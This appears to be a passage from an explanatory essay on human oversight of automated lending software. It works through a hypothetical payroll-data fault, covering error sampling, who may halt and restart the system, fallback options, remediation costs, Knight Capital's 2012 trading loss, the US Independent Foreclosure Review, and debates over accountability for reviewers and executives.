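Suppose the company that supplies the lender's payroll data changes its file format at the start of March, and the lender's software stops counting overtime pay. The software normally refuses 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants who have overtime pay each month. It now refuses 3,000, so the lender's wrong decisions double to 2,000 a month. In March reviewers find 18 errors, just below the threshold. In April they find the 20th error on the seventeenth working day. The lender has no reason to wait for the end of the month, because the count cannot fall.

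A senior reviewer first rereads the 20 files that the first reviewers objected to, which takes five hours, and then rereads some of the files they passed. Rereading only the objections could only lower the count. The same one-sided checking biased SNAP's figures.

The next step is to look for a common cause. Ten of the 20 errors are refusals of applicants with overtime pay, who make up only 5% of the files. The probability of ten or more such refusals by chance is about one in 90 million, so the pattern would be convincing even if staff had compared the files on hundreds of features. Four of the other ten errors are refusals of parents on parental allowance. That older fault did not trigger the alarm because its 400 errors a month were part of the normal 1% on which the lender based its threshold.

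The lender then restricts the software. Ignoring overtime can only understate an applicant's income, so this fault does not cause wrongful approvals. The lender can let approvals continue and hold only the refusals of applicants with overtime pay, about 150 a day.

Since the change, the software has refused about 5,550 people with overtime pay, some 1,850 of them wrongly. Reading all those files would take nearly 1,400 hours. Once engineers have repaired the software, they can rerun the refusals in minutes and see which decisions change. Reviewers can then read 300 of the roughly 3,700 refusals that did not change. If they find no error of this kind, the rule of three, adjusted because reviewers catch only 60% of such errors, implies that the rerun missed at most about 60 people.

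The lender offers the 1,850 people their loans, subject to the legal checks on whether they can still afford them. Someone who borrowed $5,000 elsewhere in the meantime, at a rate ten percentage points higher, has paid up to $500 a year more, and the lender should repay that extra amount. It should contact everyone affected, because few people appeal a refusal. A wrongful approval is harder to undo, since the borrower may have spent the money. The lender can waive interest and fees, but it can't simply demand the loan back.

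After the restart, reviewers read an extra 300 files a month from applicants with overtime pay, and the lender closes the alarm if the reviewers find four errors or fewer. This happens about 96% of the time if the group's error rate is back to 1%, but only about 5% of the time if it is still 5%. Finding fewer than 20 errors in one month's ordinary sample would be weaker evidence, because that happens in 18% of months even when the error rate has doubled.

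### Who may stop the software

| Step | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the errors | Senior reviewer outside the lending department | The department under review should not judge its own errors |
| Stop the affected decisions | Risk manager on duty, without prior approval | Errors accumulate while people wait for a meeting |
| Search past cases and set repayments | Chief risk officer, using a central budget | A department that pays from its own budget gains by defining the affected group narrowly |
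| Restart the software | Chief risk officer, after engineers show that the repair works | The people who want volume back should not decide when it is safe |
| Close the alarm | Internal audit, using the extra sample | Someone who did not manage the repair should check it |

The lending department should not hold these powers if its pay depends on how many loans it makes. In this case it might act quickly, because the fault is losing it customers. It would have much less reason to hurry if the software were approving too many people. The lender can't predict which kind of fault will come next, so the same independent people should hold the powers in both cases. The head of lending can also be allowed to stop the software, but not to restart it.

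Even the chief risk officer can only control what the lender runs. Reid and colleagues point out that when AI agents from several organisations interact, no single organisation can act on the whole system. The lender likewise can't repair its supplier's files, but it can stop using them.

### When people cannot take over

The lender's 2,000 monthly reviews take 500 hours. Having people make all 100,000 decisions would take 25,000 hours, or about 167 full-time staff. Four reviewers doing nothing else could decide 120 cases a day, fewer than the 150 refusals the lender is holding because of the overtime fault. If the lender stopped the software, about 5,000 applications would join the queue every day. Clearing a three-day backlog would take the four reviewers about six months.

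A stop button is therefore useful only if the lender has decided what happens next.

| Fallback | When it works | Drawback for this lender |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Engineers can repair the software within days, and it can then clear the queue | Applicants who need money quickly may borrow at a worse rate |
| Simpler rule | Some decisions are safe despite the fault | Approving people on basic pay alone leaves 3,000 cases a month for staff |
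| Earlier model version | The new version caused the fault | The old version would misread the supplier's new format too |
| Closing one product | The fault affects one product and no safe rule exists | The lender turns away every applicant for that product |

For the overtime fault, the best choice is to approve applicants who qualify on basic pay alone, hold the remaining cases for a few days, and have analysts decide the urgent ones. Closing a product would make more sense if the lender had found fraudulent applications that it could not distinguish from honest ones.

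The Financial Stability Board's draft suggests matching the response to the finding. Mild concerns may call only for further tests and closer monitoring, while worse results can justify limiting the software to lower-risk uses, redeveloping it or retiring it. The draft also describes a large bank that tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it did not consistently outperform the existing non-AI model. The bank postponed the new model and kept using the old one, which was easy because it had not yet switched. A lender that retired its old model two years ago may no longer have the data feeds or staff to run it.

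### Knight Capital

Some systems do damage before people can meet to decide what to do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a fault that ran for about 45 minutes and cost a brokerage more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute.

In July 2012 Knight installed new software on the eight servers that sent its share orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. On 1 August, new orders activated the old code, which kept sending orders after the originals had been filled. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

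Staff had received 97 automated e-mails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and exceeding the limit did not stop any orders. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. This activated the old code on those servers as well and increased the losses.

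For card payments or AI agents, the initial halt should therefore be automatic, and people should then decide whether to restart. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A similar check on outputs would help the lender. Among applicants with overtime pay, the fault raises daily refusals from about 100 to 150, while chance typically moves the number by about 8. A program tracking this group could detect the fault on the first day, nearly two months before the review sample did. Among all applicants, however, daily refusals rise only from 2,000 to 2,050, which would look like ordinary variation. The program also could not detect the parental-allowance fault if that rule was present from the start, because the refusal rate never changed.

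Knight had received a warning the year before, in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data for live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. The lender would make the same mistake if it repaired the overtime field without checking how its software reads bonus and pension data from the same supplier.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

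Searching past cases can go wrong too, if each file takes a long time and nobody has decided when to stop. After the robo-signing scandal, US regulators ordered mortgage companies to hire consultants to find borrowers the companies had harmed in foreclosures in 2009 and 2010. *Foreclosure Review* (2013), by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, reports that about 4.3 million borrowers were eligible and that consultants planned to review more than 800,000 loans. Some files had over 2,000 pages, a full review could take 50 hours, and one consultant used 16,000 test questions.

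By August 2012 the consultants had cost $1.7 billion and expected to need at least $2 billion more, according to GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014). They had finished about 14% of the planned files for the companies that settled first. The OCC estimated that the full reviews would lead to $1.2 billion in compensation. In 2013 the regulators ended the reviews at 15 of the 16 companies. Those 15 instead paid $3.9 billion to about 4.4 million borrowers, whether or not the borrowers had been harmed. Payments ranged from $300 to $125,000 and averaged about $890.

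The $1.2 billion estimate was uncertain because it assumed that 6.5% of borrowers had suffered financial harm. That was the average in the finished files, but the rate at individual companies ranged from zero to 23.9%, and some had finished very few files. GAO recalculated the compensation under different assumptions and concluded that $3.9 billion was generally within a reasonable range. Even at the highest harm rate, its estimate was $3.7 billion. Making the payments was faster than finishing the search, but the regulators gave up on finding out which borrowers the companies had harmed.

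GAO's criticism of the sampling is more useful to the lender. The regulators specified a precision of 3% and a confidence level of 95%, but not the error rate that consultants should expect. Eight of the 14 original reviews assumed an error rate of zero, even though the regulators had ordered the reviews because they already knew of faults. Some consultants sampled about 100 loans in a category and others about 370. One consultant would investigate further after a single error and another only after five, so borrowers with the same problem could have been treated differently.

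The regulators also did not require a random sample of all of each company's borrowers. Most consultants took one anyway, but sample sizes ranged from about 100 to 6,500 loans. Regulators told GAO they wanted to find harmed borrowers, not estimate an error rate. GAO replied that a sample could do both. Comparing the estimated number of harmed borrowers with the number found would have shown when a consultant had searched enough. Federal Reserve staff had expected consultants to continue until they found no more errors, but finding no errors in a sample shows that few remain only if the sample is large enough. GAO also thought larger first samples might have saved time, because it is hard to see a pattern in one or two errors.

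The Treasury Department inspector general's *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* reports that the OCC had not comprehensively tested whether individual reviews were objective and consistent. Such tests were more important because the mortgage companies had proposed and hired the consultants themselves.

The lender can calculate when to stop searching and pay everyone in a group. Let *h* be the share of the group that the lender harmed, *m* the average compensation and *c* the cost of checking one file. Paying everyone costs *m* per file, and checking first costs *c* + *h* × *m*. Checking is therefore cheaper if

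*c* < (1 − *h*) × *m*

A third of the refused applicants with overtime pay were wrongly refused. If their compensation would average $300 each, checking a file before paying costs $10 and saves $200 on average, because two thirds of the group are owed nothing. If each check took 50 hours and cost $2,000, the lender should pay the whole group without checking. It should still rerun the applications, because money does not replace a loan that an applicant needed.

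### Executives and junior reviewers

Naming a responsible executive can make the lender act sooner, because nobody can assume that another department is handling the alarm. But a signature alone adds little. US rules required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that its controls complied with the market-access rule. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this wording was an unintentional drafting error, which the chief executive had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and the reviews behind them had never considered whether the order router could malfunction. Knight settled the charges for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

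Making a named executive responsible strengthens review if that person has the power to stop the software, controls the budget for repairs, and regularly sees evidence that could prove them wrong. At the lender, this evidence would include the number of errors found, the detection rate on planted errors, and the time from each alarm to the restriction that followed. If the executive's bonus also depends on loan volume, being responsible may instead give them a reason to keep the count below 20.

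A junior reviewer is in a very different position. Elish's 2019 paper *Moral crumple zones*, cited in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), compares people who have little control over an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame when the system fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The lender's reviewers pass 8 errors a month. If four people share the work, each signs off on about 24 wrong decisions a year while performing exactly as the lender expects. Disciplining one of them because a customer complained would mostly punish them for bad luck.

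*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a condition called "tracing", which is met when a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. By this test, when a reviewer reads a file after the decision has taken effect, the managers who chose the software, the workload and the sample are responsible for the decision, not the reviewer. But a reviewer who had the documents and fifteen minutes, and still approved files unread, is responsible for the false record of the review.

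### Should firms have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green (2021) argues that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms let agencies and vendors avoid accountability for the harm those algorithms cause. He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process. Green has also stressed practical limits on overseers, who he says "are on a tight schedule" (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

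The first part of the proposal suits a lender well. Before launch, the lender could test its reviewers on 100 planted errors under normal working conditions and decide not to rely on the reviewers if they found only 20. The second part has no close equivalent in lending, because a lender's customers do not vote on its software. Approval by the board or a supervisor would be the nearest substitute, but neither represents the applicants.

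*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes practical difficulties with testing. Empirical tests need substantial expertise in research methods and user studies, which a small lender may not have. Checklists are easier but provide weaker evidence that oversight works. It is also unclear how often a firm should repeat either. The time required is a fairly weak objection to tests with planted errors, since reading 100 of them takes 25 hours. The uncertainty about how often to test is a stronger objection, because reviewers who do well before launch may do worse after six months in which the software is nearly always right. A sensible rule would be to repeat the test every year, and whenever the software, the workload or much of the team changes.

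Another objection is that the proposal may hold automated systems to a higher standard than the human decisions they replace. Skitka's students, for example, did better overall with the computer aid despite the errors it caused. If a lender had to keep a worse manual process until it proved that its oversight of the software worked, the delay would harm some applicants. The evidence should therefore compare the whole system, including its reviewers, with the lender's previous process.

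A detection test also does not measure what happens after reviewers find the errors. Knight's staff saw the position growing but could not stop it in time. The lender can rehearse its response by putting a fault into a copy of its system without telling the people on duty which decisions it affects. It can then time how long they take to find the fault, restrict the affected decisions and switch to the fallback.
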